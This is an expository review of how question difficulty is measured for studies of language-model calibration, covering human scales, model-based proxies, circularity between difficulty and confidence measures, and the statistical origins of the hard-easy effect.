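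The time people take to answer a question depends on how much work it involves as well as how difficult it is. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ten simple additions marked as a single question. The question takes much longer than one addition but requires no better grasp of arithmetic. It is still easier to get wrong, since someone who gets each sum right 95 percent of the time will get all ten right only about 60 percent of the time. For trivia, time is a nearly useless measure of difficulty, because people usually know the answer within seconds or not at all.

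### Expert ratings and school levels

An expert can also read a question and rate its difficulty on a scale, without needing an answer key. The rating's reliability depends heavily on how well the scale is defined. Language teachers have an unusually good scale, the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which has six levels with published descriptions. In *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment*, Ehara (2026) had two language models rate 10,004 English sentences that two experts had each rated on this scale.

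Agreement was modest even here. One of Ehara's methods for predicting disagreements did no better than chance, and at chance level a method's average precision is about equal to the share of cases that are disagreements. Its precision implies that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b differed from one expert on roughly half the sentences and from the other on nearly two thirds. If so, the experts must have disagreed with each other on at least one sentence in ten. This is a strict test, because being one level out counts as a disagreement, but it uses the best available kind of scale. Ehara notes that rating by hand takes expertise and time, and that science and mathematics still need a comparably rigorous scale. A physics benchmark with ratings of "easy", "medium" and "hard" should therefore report how often its raters agreed.

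School grades and course levels take even less work to collect, because each question is usually given the level of the exam or course it came from rather than its own rating. They don't require an answer key either. But a grade shows when pupils are taught a topic, not how many of them can answer a particular question about it. An exam for 14-year-olds normally contains some questions that nearly all of them get right and some that few do.

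The Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), an American organisation that trains students for mathematics competitions, has a difficulty scale for competition problems. *RIDE* notes that researchers now use language models to assign levels on this scale automatically, so a label that appears to record difficulty for people may be a model's estimate of it.

### Rubrics for what a question demands

The most ambitious approach describes each question by the abilities and knowledge needed to answer it. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics and used them to build a question set called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each rubric runs from 0 to "5+" and gives a description and three example questions for every level. A puzzle about what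 follows if all A are B and some B are C might score 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other people's minds.

OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing nearly 290,000 labels. Its agreement with the consensus of five people was high, averaging 0.86. According to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, *Nature* published the study in 2026. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes the labelling model as working from the prompt and giving one number per rubric, so the procedure takes mostly computing time and needs no answer key.

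The labels depend on which model applies the rubric. When Ehara gave two models the same CEFR descriptions, gpt-oss-120b put 30 of the 10,004 sentences in the top two levels, and Alibaba's Qwen3 put 436 there. Anyone using a rubric should therefore publish the labels and name the model that produced them.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a later analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, describes the levels in human terms. For most areas of knowledge, level 3 is high school, level 4 is undergraduate study and level 5 is graduate study or beyond. On the scale for amount of work, each level above the lowest few takes a competent person about ten times as long as the level below, and level 5 takes at least 16 hours. These times are a labelling model's estimates.

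The same analysis also compares language models with real students, using international success rates on 183 questions from TIMSS, a test for 13- to 14-year-olds. Models overtook students at about the top-fifth level between mid-2023 and mid-2024, on every group of abilities that could be compared. But ADeLe has no questions above level 5, and the best models now score above 5 on every group, so a calibration study of a new model would lack questions at the hard end of the scale.

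Researchers who want a single difficulty score also need a rule for combining the 18 numbers in a profile. Sorting by the highest level, for example, would group a question at level 5 for reasoning and at most 2 for everything else with a question at level 5 throughout, though the first is presumably easier. Researchers should choose the rule before they look at any confidence scores.

### How well human measures predict model failures

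Kordi and colleagues compared their Rasch difficulties, based on more than 4,000 models per benchmark, with the human measures available for the same questions. They counted answer length, question length and number of reasoning steps among the human measures, although these describe the text rather than anyone's performance. The table gives the rank correlations they report, where 1 means the same order of difficulty and 0 means no relation.

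| Measure | Benchmark | Correlation with Rasch difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.56 |
| Answer length | MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | −0.13 |
| Answer length | IFEval (following instructions) | −0.14 |
| Answer length | GPQA-Extended (graduate-level science) | −0.17 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | −0.28 |
| Reasoning steps | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.49 |
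| Reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Question length | BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 0.42 |
| School grade, expert rating and type of thinking required | ARC (school science) | Weakly positive |
| High school or college label | MMLU-Pro | Little or no positive relation |

Most of the correlations, including those not listed, were between −0.3 and 0.3. The text measures are the least consistent, since the number of reasoning steps is moderately useful in one mathematics benchmark and useless in another. The 0.56 contradicts the paper's appendix, which describes the correlation with answer length as negative throughout and names only the 0.49 and the 0.42 as moderate positive results.

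Random error in the Rasch scores can't explain the weak results, because the order of the questions barely changed when the researchers refitted the scores with a random quarter of the models. Faulty answer keys don't seem to explain them either, since a manual check of the hardest GSM8K questions found only five wrong keys, under 4 percent. But the human labels are coarse, and a three-level rating can't rank questions within a level. The MATH questions also all came from the benchmark's top difficulty level, so the official levels couldn't be tested, and restricting the range usually lowers a correlation.

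Some mismatches are easy to understand. One high school statistics question that ranked among the hardest for models asks for the smallest sample that gives a margin of error of 2.5 percent. The formula gives 1,536.6, and the options include both 1,536 and 1,537, so a solver who understands the method can still get the answer wrong by rounding down. A postgraduate question on "High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering" was among the easiest for models. The correct option says that the technique uses short, intense pulses, which a solver could almost guess from the name. In both cases the difficulty depends heavily on the answer options, which are not reflected in the course level because it describes only the topic.

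*RIDE* found a similarly weak relation in mathematics. Across its 2,000 questions, the difficulty estimated from 35 models had a correlation of 0.34 with the AoPS level. Averaging over the questions at each level removes much of the noise from individual questions, but the correlation between level and mean accuracy was still only −0.52. The published coefficients are consistent with a scale of ten levels. If so, the models did worse at the higher level in 34 of the 45 pairs of levels and better in the other 11. The questions came from a collection of hard problems, so the correlation might be stronger over a wider range of difficulty.

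None of these comparisons used human solve rates, so they show that labels about questions are weak guides to model difficulty, but not that people and models struggle with different questions. The Dutch puzzles are better evidence on the broader claim because they come with answers from people. Van Noord and Voors grouped the puzzles by how many of their three human answers were correct and measured each model's accuracy in each group.

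| Correct human answers | Puzzles | Gemma 3 (27B) | GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 43 | 21.3% | 46.5% | 72.5% |
| 1 of 3 | 47 | 33.3% | 63.5% | 90.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 53 | 41.5% | 75.8% | 93.4% |
| 3 of 3 | 57 | 55.8% | 87.4% | 95.3% |

All three columns rise steadily, so puzzles that are hard for people tend to be hard for models too. Familiarity may be part of the reason. The answer's frequency in Dutch news text correlated at 0.45 with model accuracy and at 0.34 with human success.

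But the human scale is far less informative about the strongest model. With maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, solved 72.5 percent of the puzzles that all three people missed and between 90 and 95 percent of those in each of the other three groups. The first result is less surprising than it sounds, because three people will all miss a puzzle one time in eight even if half the population can solve it. The small differences among the other groups are a bigger problem for a calibration study, because they leave little variation in difficulty.

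There is also evidence that detailed human descriptions of questions can predict model failures quite well. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a given model would answer a given question correctly, using mainly the question's demand levels. It did better than programs that worked directly from the text, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks. This is compatible with the weak correlations above, because the program had many measures and could learn how much each mattered for a particular model. But it learned this from the model's own right and wrong answers, so its predictions are not a purely human measure of difficulty.

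### A calibration study based on school levels

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, used levels of human education and expertise as the measure of difficulty when testing for the hard-easy effect. They took high school and college questions in physics, chemistry and biology from MMLU, and expert questions in the same subjects from GPQA, which was written by people who had doctorates or were studying for them. They tested Llama 3 (70B), Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and compared several ways of eliciting confidence.

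In the ordinary method, the model gave an answer and its confidence. In the researchers' method, the model read ten questions and estimated how many it could answer, and it answered them in a separate prompt. The table shows the results averaged over the three subjects. Accuracy is for the ordinary method, and ECE is in percentage points.

| Model | Level | Accuracy | ECE, ordinary method | ECE, separate estimate |
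|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | High school | 82% | 12 | 10 |
| | College | 74% | 20 | 14 |
| | Expert | 49% | 37 | 16 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | High school | 72% | 17 | 14 |
| | College | 66% | 21 | 13 |
| | Expert | 40% | 43 | 17 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | High school | 66% | 25 | 16 |
| | College | 64% | 26 | 9 |
| | Expert | 36% | 49 | 16 |

With the ordinary method, all three models were much worse calibrated on the expert questions (GPQA) than on the college questions. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' confidence responds to difficulty less than people's does. This finding is solid for these two sets of questions. Anyone relying on a model's stated confidence would have been misled far more often on GPQA.

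It is much harder to say that difficulty caused the decline. The college and expert questions come from different benchmarks, with different authors and methods of selecting questions. The high school and college questions both come from MMLU, and there the level mattered less than the subject. GPT-4o had an ECE of 21 points in high school physics and only 4 in college biology. Claude 3 Sonnet did slightly better on college physics than on high school physics (52 against 49 percent), although a gap that small could easily be chance.

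The rise in ECE between college and expert questions also depended on how confidence was elicited. ECE rose by 2 to 7 points with the separate estimate, compared with 17 to 23 points with the ordinary method. The two ECE figures are not strictly comparable, because one method produces a single estimate for ten questions. Still, the size of the decline in calibration is not a property of the questions alone.

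A study that finds no decline in calibration across human levels is even harder to interpret. Suppose a model is always 85 percent confident, and is right on 90 percent of the questions that are easy for it and 50 percent of those that are hard for it. Its calibration gap (confidence minus accuracy) is −5 points on the easy questions and +35 on the hard ones, a difference of 40 points. Now suppose that 45 percent of the "high school" questions and 55 percent of the "college" questions are hard for the model. The gaps for the two levels are then 13 and 17 points, and many studies would be too small to detect this 4-point difference.

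A simple safeguard is to report the focal model's accuracy at every level. If accuracy hardly changes, as with Claude 3 Sonnet between high school and college, the levels don't separate questions by difficulty for that model, so the study can't test whether such difficulty affects calibration. If accuracy falls, the levels do separate questions this way, but something else that differs between levels may still explain a change in calibration.

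### The case for human scales

Human scales have one clear advantage over model-based scores: new models don't change them. The success rate of 13-year-olds on a TIMSS question stays the same, for example, so a researcher can compare the calibration of a 2024 model and a 2026 model on the same stratum of human difficulty, at least until new models get nearly everything in it right.

Human difficulty also matters because people have to decide whether to trust a model's answers. Suppose a model is 90 percent confident and 70 percent accurate on two sets of questions, and its users can answer the first set themselves but not the second. Both sets are equally hard for the model, and its calibration gap is 20 points on each. Users will catch many of the errors on the first set, but on the second they have little besides the model's confidence to judge by. If overconfidence grows with human difficulty,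 people are least able to notice it where it is worst, which is a practical problem even if difficulty for the model doesn't explain the pattern.

For this purpose, the reference population should be the people who will supervise the model. A hospital would learn more from practising doctors' solve rates than from a label marking a question as part of a medical school exam. Solve rates are unavailable for questions whose answers nobody knows. The only human measures for comparing those questions with the ones on which researchers measured calibration are estimated times, expert ratings and rubrics.

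The best design would collect solve rates on the same questions from people and from models other than the one being studied. Researchers could then compare questions that are equally hard for these other models but differ in difficulty for people, and questions that are equally hard for people but differ in difficulty for the other models. If the calibration gap changes only in the second comparison, human difficulty was probably a proxy for model difficulty.

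## Disagreement, answer length and self-ratings as substitutes

When solve rates are unavailable, as they are for unsolved questions, researchers can use a difficulty proxy instead. The five proxies below need no answer key, and four of them need only one model. But several are also common measures of confidence, so using them can make a calibration study circular.

### Five proxies and how to compute them

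Disagreement between models is the share of model pairs that give different answers. If five models answer B, B, B, C and D, seven of the ten pairs differ, so disagreement is 0.7.

Semantic entropy measures how much one model's answers vary when it answers the same question several times. The researcher groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "one half" and "0.5", and calculates

$$H = -\sum_c \hat p_c \ln \hat p_c ,$$

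where $\hat p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If four of seven answers fall in one group and three in another, $H$ is 0.68. It is 0 when all seven agree and 1.95 when all seven differ.

Instability under rewording measures how often a model's answers disagree across versions of a question that differ in form but not in meaning. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the small model Qwen3-8B, which correctly chose option E on a problem about a complex number. The researchers then gave it seven rewordings, including a dialogue and a Chinese translation. It chose E twice and A three times, and two replies contained no answer their program could extract. Of the 21 possible pairs of replies, one agrees on E and three agree on A, so instability is 1 − 4/21, or 0.81.

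Answer length is the number of tokens in a model's reply, including any reasoning. If a model writes 100, 120 and 140 tokens for three versions of a question, the question's length score is the average, 120. A self-rating is the number a model gives when asked how hard a question is. If a model rates three questions 2, 4 and 3 on a five-point scale, it ranks the second as hardest.

### How well the proxies predict other models' failures

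Bao and colleagues tested whether signals from one model predict which problems other models get wrong. They ran eight open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on 500 problems from each of HARP and E2H-AMC, two sets of competition mathematics problems with human difficulty labels. When testing one model's signals, they defined a problem's difficulty as the share of the other seven models that got it wrong. Leaving out the tested model prevents its own mistakes from raising the score.

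The table shows each signal's average rank correlation with this difficulty score, first for all problems and then only for those the focal model answered correctly. Mean token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The averages cover four focal models for rewording and semantic entropy, and eight for length and token entropy over all problems.

| Signal | E2H-AMC, all | HARP, all | E2H-AMC, correct only | HARP, correct only |
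|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instability under rewording | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Length | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Self-rated difficulty reached 0.39 on E2H-AMC and 0.47 on HARP. The models' stated chance of failure did slightly worse, at 0.29 and 0.39.

A proxy that has a correlation of about 0.5 with difficulty is good enough for sorting a large set of problems into broad groups, but many individual problems will be misplaced. If both measures followed bell curves, splitting the problems in half by the proxy would put about a third of them in the wrong half.

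Some of the error comes from noise in the difficulty scores. Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways and compared the groups' difficulty rankings. The median correlation between the rankings was 0.82 on E2H-AMC and 0.46 on HARP. A rough correction for this noise would raise the correlation for rewording from 0.53 to about 0.69 on HARP, and from 0.56 to about 0.59 on E2H-AMC.

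The correlations persist among problems the focal model answered correctly, so the signals do more than separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Bao and colleagues infer that the signals contain information about difficulty beyond the focal model's own correctness. But one correct answer doesn't mean that a model reliably solves a problem. Qwen3-8B solved the complex-number problem in its original wording but in only two of the seven rewordings. It also failed the original wording of an easy algebra problem and solved all seven rewordings. The problems in the "correct only" columns can therefore still differ in the focal model's chance of success, which may explain much of the remaining correlation. Among problems the focal model got wrong, the average correlations were only 0.14 to 0.21.

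These proxies are also not substitutes for human difficulty. The share of the eight models that failed a problem correlated with the human labels at 0.54 on E2H-AMC and 0.35 on HARP.

Outside mathematics, the correlations for rewording were lower, between 0.24 and 0.48 on reading comprehension, logic and academic knowledge. That part of the study used three models, so each difficulty score presumably came from only the other two.

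### When the proxy is also the confidence score

Researchers often measure a model's confidence by sampling several answers and taking the share that match the most common one. If they also use the spread of those samples to sort questions by difficulty, each stratum contains answers with similar confidence, so the strata are effectively confidence bins.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 true-or-false questions three times each. Every question is equally hard for it, and each answer independently has an 80 percent chance of being right. The researcher scores the majority answer, takes the share of matching samples as confidence, and labels unanimous questions "easy" and split ones "hard". These are the expected results:

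| Stratum | Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Easy" (all three agree) | 520 | 100% | 98.5% | +1.5 points |
| "Hard" (two against one) | 480 | 66.7% | 80% | −13.3 points |

Calibration seems much worse on the questions labeled hard, although no question is harder than any other. Sorting by other models' solve rates instead would put the same mix of unanimous and split answers in every stratum. Each stratum would then have an expected confidence of 84 percent, an accuracy of 89.6 percent and a gap of −5.6 points.

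With real models, the distortion can go the other way. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that students on a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question in each run. On graduate-level science questions, the full-size GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 percent of samples in 77 percent of cases, and that answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. Mean agreement over all questions was 89 percent, so it must have been at least about 92 percent in the high-agreement group. A study that used agreement to measure both difficulty and confidence would therefore find that confidence exceeded accuracy by about 40 points or more on its "easy" questions.

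The table shows which pairings avoid this problem. "Risky" means the two measures use different calculations but both depend on the focal model's uncertainty, so the strata still partly sort answers by confidence.

| Difficulty proxy | Confidence from agreement between samples | Stated confidence | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between other models | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Entropy, instability, length or self-rating from another model | Safe | Safe | Safe |
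| Focal model's semantic entropy | Circular | Risky | Circular for short answers |
| Focal model's instability under rewording | Circular | Risky | Risky |
| Focal model's length | Risky | Risky | Risky |
| Focal model's self-rating | Risky | Circular | Risky |

Semantic entropy overlaps with token probabilities because a model draws its samples from those probabilities. If the answer is a single letter, the spread of many samples simply estimates the letters' probabilities. The "safe" pairings are safe only if the other models aren't fine-tuned versions of the focal model or its base model. Drawing new samples for the confidence score would remove the chance effect in the true-or-false example, but the strata would still rank questions by the focal model's uncertainty.

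Self-ratings are especially hard to separate from stated confidence when a model gives both in one reply. In *Alvorada-Bench*, Godoy (2025) had 20 models answer 4,515 Brazilian university entrance questions and give a confidence score and a difficulty rating with each answer. Models reported more uncertainty on questions they rated as harder, which Godoy interprets as human-like awareness of their own thinking. But a model that has just written a confidence of 9 out of 10 is likely to write a low difficulty beside it, whether or not either is accurate.

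### When models share a mistake

Disagreement between other models avoids the circularity, but disagreement can be the same for an easy question and a hard one. Suppose 15 models answer two questions. On the first, 12 are right and three choose the same wrong option. On the second, three are right and 12 choose the same wrong option. In both cases, 36 of the 105 pairs of models disagree, so disagreement is 0.34, although the solve rates are 80 and 20 percent.

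Models often choose the same wrong answer, so they can agree on a question that is difficult for them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models share more of their errors, so disagreement may become a worse proxy for difficulty as models improve.

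Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how often two models will accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the probability is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept a given false claim 4 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for the models' outputs, the rate doubles to 8 percent. They tested 15 open models and adjusted for a tendency to say yes. In the worst case, 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

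Choosing models from different families helped only slightly. In a test that read the models' judgements from their internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text), this choice lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but it reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent.

In a calibration study, questions that produce these shared mistakes end up in the "easy" stratum. Suppose 100 questions have low disagreement and the focal model is 95 percent confident on all of them. It gets 95 percent of 80 easy questions right, but only 10 percent of the 20 that involve a shared misconception. Its accuracy is 78 percent and its gap is +17 points, although it is perfectly calibrated on the 80 easy questions. If its gap on the "hard" stratum were also +17 points, the study would find no decline in calibration between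 the two strata. Disagreement can also be high on an easy question if the wording has more than one reasonable reading.

The spread of one model's samples has the same weakness, because a model can make the same mistake in every sample. Rewording the question sometimes exposes such mistakes, but it can also introduce new ones. Bao and colleagues count a reply with no extractable answer as disagreeing with every other reply. If the two missing answers in the complex-number example had been E, instability would have been 0.57 instead of 0.81. Researchers should therefore report how many answers their program failed to extract.

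### What length measures

Some models write longer answers than others. When Bao and colleagues had two models reason step by step through the same set of test questions, Qwen3-8B, using its built-in thinking mode, averaged 4,143 tokens and Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged 755. Averaging raw lengths across models would give the wordiest model the most influence, so it is better to rank questions by length within each model before averaging.

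Answer length also depends on format, because a proof or a computer program takes more tokens than a single letter even when it is easy. This may partly explain why Kordi and colleagues found such inconsistent correlations between answer length and difficulty. Limits on output length compress the hard end of the scale. On E2H-AMC, 41 of Qwen3-8B's 500 original replies reached the limit, so the hardest of those problems can't be identified by length.

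Even within one model, answer length can reflect human difficulty more than the model's own chance of failure. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). The model wrote more on problems that students had found harder, including ones it could solve comfortably, and more effort strengthened this pattern. Longer answers were also less likely to be correct, so length partly predicted failure. But if questions are grouped by answer length, the long-answer group may include many problems that are hard for students and easy for the model.

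### Asking models how hard a question is

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested self-ratings with 38 models and 60 graduate microeconomics problems. Each model rated the problems from 1 to 10 without solving them, and answered them in separate conversations. The table groups the model-problem pairs into approximate quarters by rating.

| Rating | Accuracy | Never solved in ten attempts |
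|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 14.2% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 42.3% |

The ratings identified a group of hard problems but barely separated the rest. Their correlation with accuracy, pooled across all the models, was only −0.185. Pooling probably makes the ratings look worse than they are, since one model's 5 may mean the same as another's 7. Bao and colleagues got stronger results for self-ratings by calculating correlations within each model, although they compared the ratings with other models' failures.

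Akimitsu also added an irrelevant passage to each problem. Accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points, but the models rated the altered problems about 0.2 points easier on average. The drop in rated difficulty could be chance (p = 0.07), but the ratings showed no sign of the added difficulty. Sorting by self-rating would therefore tend to put the altered problems in the same stratum as the originals or an easier one.

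Other studies ask models to predict how difficult questions are for students. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, ten models rated 1,031 questions from Brazil's ENEM exam. Even with the best prompt for each model, the rank correlations with official difficulty ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. The models usually rated questions as easier than they were, and their typical errors were 1.40 to 2.25 points on a ten-point scale. Giving every question the average difficulty would have produced a typical error of 1.19. Some ratings also depended heavily on the prompt. Across eight prompts, GPT-4o's ratings of a typical question had a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

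*The "Easy Trap"* (La Hadi, Alibasa and colleagues, 2026) found better agreement on 32 arithmetic questions that 770 Indonesian undergraduates had answered. Rank correlations between four AI systems' ratings and the questions' IRT difficulties ranged from 0.52 to 0.70. But the systems badly underestimated the difficulty of some fraction questions. They gave 100 ÷ ½ an average difficulty of 12 out of 100, though only 34 percent of the students got it right. La Hadi and colleagues attribute the common wrong answers, 50 and 100, to a belief that division makes numbers smaller. They suggest that the systems rate questions by when schools teach the topic and overlook misconceptions that persist into adulthood.

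### Reading difficulty from a model's activations

A model may contain information about difficulty that its ratings don't reflect. Researchers look for it by fitting a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a property of a question from the model's activations.

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, fitted probes to 60 models. The best predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with human difficulty on AMC problems, but only 0.58 with difficulty based on other models' answers to GSM8K problems. The questions and the source of the difficulty labels both differ between these two results, so comparing them can't show which caused the difference.

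Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues removed this problem by using both kinds of difficulty on the same AMC problems. Probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. For gpt-oss-20b, the success-rate figure fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.40 at high effort.

These data show a gap between human and model difficulty, but two details make it less striking. A formula that used only the words in each problem reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty, which means much of that information is available without looking inside a model. The success rates for gpt-oss-20b also came from only five attempts per problem. At high effort, the model probably solved most problems every time, which would leave little variation for a probe to predict.

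A probe needs training questions of known difficulty, but it can then score new questions without an answer key. Whether it is safe for a calibration study depends on its training labels. A probe trained on students' results estimates human difficulty. If it is trained on the focal model's right and wrong answers, it estimates that model's chance of success, and sorting questions by that estimate brings back the circularity.

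## Keeping the difficulty estimate separate from the answers being scored

Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time on every question and always says it is 70 percent sure. It is perfectly calibrated, and all questions are equally hard for it. A researcher who doesn't know this samples five answers to each question and measures difficulty by how many are correct. She then calculates the calibration gap (confidence minus accuracy) from the same five answers.

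| Correct answers out of five | Share of questions | Accuracy | Gap, same answers | Gap, fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0% | +0.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.8% | 20% | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 13.2% | 40% | +0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 30.9% | 60% | +0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 36.0% | 80% | −0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 16.8% | 100% | −0.3 | 0 |

The "hard" questions are only the ones on which the model was unlucky, although the result looks like a textbook hard-easy effect. If the researcher keeps her groups and samples five new answers to each question, then in every group about 70 percent of the new answers are correct and the expected gap between confidence and accuracy is zero.

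The same thing happens with a solve rate if the focal model's own answer counts towards it. Suppose the focal model and nine others each answer every question once, and each has an independent 70 percent chance of being right. On questions that exactly four of the ten solved, the focal model is right 40 percent of the time on average, so if its confidence is always 70 percent, its gap there is about +0.3. The false gaps are usually smaller in larger pools. With 1,000 such models, about 95 percent of the solve rates would fall between 0.67 and 0.73, so the false gaps would seldom exceed 0.03.

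### Three statistical effects

Psychologists encountered this problem long before anyone tested a language model. Juslin and colleagues describe three statistical effects, each sufficient to produce a hard-easy effect.

One distortion comes from the limits of the confidence scale. In the usual two-choice experiment, confidence runs from 0.5 to 1. The gap between average confidence and the proportion of correct answers therefore can't be negative if people get half the questions right, and can't be positive if they get them all right. Random errors in reported confidence cancel in the middle of the scale, but near the ends they pull the average report toward the middle. Suppose someone is 98 percent sure, and her reports are equally likely to be 5 points too high or too low. She reports 93 percent half the time and 100 percent the other half, because the scale stops there, so her average report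 is 96.5 percent. If she is 52 percent sure, she reports 50 or 57 percent, for an average of 53.5 percent.

The same upper limit applies to language models. The lower limit is 0.25 for a model that picks the most likely of four options and 0 for one that writes its own answer.

Another effect arises because accuracy appears on both axes of a graph of the gap against accuracy. The gap is confidence minus accuracy, so a chance error in accuracy shifts both coordinates of a point. Juslin and colleagues call this linear dependency and illustrate it with four groups of answers that all have a true accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.75. Chance makes the observed accuracies 0.80, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.70, so the gaps are −0.05, +0.05, −0.05 and +0.05. The correlation between accuracy and gap is −1, although the groups don't really differ. This is what went wrong in the five-sample example.

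The remaining effect is regression to the mean. Confidence and accuracy are imperfectly correlated, so sets of questions with unusually low accuracy tend to have less unusual mean confidence. Some of this effect comes from measurement error and would disappear with enough data, but the rest would not. If people are reliably right about 55 percent of the questions on some topic and reliably 68 percent confident, the gap will appear each time researchers repeat the experiment.

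Juslin and colleagues accept that this last part is more genuine, but they doubt that the usual psychological explanations account for it. One explanation of overconfidence is that people search their memories for evidence supporting the answer they have chosen. It would be odd if they started searching for evidence against their answers as soon as the questions became easy.

### Why a perfectly calibrated judge shows the effect

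Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out exactly when the effect appears. Let $d$ be the share of correct answers on a test and $f$ the mean confidence, so that the gap is $f-d$. There is a hard-easy effect if, over a series of tests, the gap tends to fall as accuracy rises. In other words, the covariance of $d$ and $f-d$ is negative. Expanding it gives

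$$\operatorname{cov}(d,\,f-d) = \operatorname{cov}(d,f) - \operatorname{var}(d) = \operatorname{sd}(d)\,\bigl[\operatorname{sd}(f)\operatorname{corr}(d,f) - \operatorname{sd}(d)\bigr].$$

This is negative exactly when $\operatorname{sd}(f)\operatorname{corr}(d,f) < \operatorname{sd}(d)$. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the effect must appear if mean confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. Dividing by $\operatorname{var}(d)$ shows that the slope of the gap against accuracy is the slope of confidence against accuracy, minus 1. To avoid the effect, mean confidence has to rise by at least one point for every extra point of accuracy.

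People who ignore the questions obviously fail this condition, because their confidence has no correlation with their accuracy. Merkle's example is the student who finishes a 45-minute experiment in three minutes. It is more surprising that perfect judges fail it too. Suppose a judge's confidence in every answer equals the true chance that the answer is right. On a test of limited length, accuracy will still differ from mean confidence by some amount of luck, $\varepsilon$, so $d = f + \varepsilon$ and the gap is $-\varepsilon$. Luck has no correlation with confidence, so

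$$\operatorname{cov}(d,\,f-d) = \operatorname{cov}(f+\varepsilon,\,-\varepsilon) = -\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon).$$

Good luck raises accuracy and lowers the gap, and bad luck does the reverse.

This effect is larger on shorter tests. Suppose a perfect judge's true chance of success averages 0.7 and varies between tests with a standard deviation of 0.1, and all questions within a test are equally hard. On tests of 50 questions, the variance due to luck is about 0.004 and the real variance between tests is 0.01, so the slope is −0.004/0.014, or −0.29. A test on which the judge scores 10 points below average will show about 3 points of false overconfidence. With 500 questions per test, the slope is only −0.04.

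Merkle also considered judges who report the true chance of success, $t$, plus random error with variance $\sigma^2$. These judges show the effect whenever $\sigma^2$ is less than the average of $t(1-t)$. That average is 0.167 if $t$ is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and estimates of $\sigma^2$ from real experiments are between 0.015 and 0.03. The condition fails only on tests where judges are nearly certain of every answer. Merkle concludes that the effect appears in almost every realistic experiment, and that researchers therefore learn nothing about how people form their confidence by finding it.

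This is convincing about whether the effect appears, but less so about its strength. For simplicity, Merkle assumed that every test draws its questions from the same range of difficulty, so the tests differ only by chance, in which questions are drawn and how they are answered. Studies of language models usually compare strata that researchers have deliberately made easy or hard, often with hundreds of questions in each. If the slope on such strata is −0.6, chance can account for only a little of it.

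Merkle's result also concerns the trend over many tests. Merkle cites four published comparisons in which people were more overconfident on the easier of two tests, but argues that two tests are too few to establish a trend either way. A model's results on one easy benchmark and one hard one are likewise too few to establish a trend.

### The evidence from 130 sets of questions

To see how much of the effect remains in real data, Juslin and colleagues gathered the results available to them in June 1998 for two-choice general-knowledge questions with confidence between 0.5 and 1. They found 130 sets of results, each from a different group of people. For 35 of them, the original researchers had defined a population, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and drawn from it at random. Juslin and colleagues call these samples representative. They classed the other 95 as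 selected, including any whose source didn't explain how the researchers had chosen the questions.

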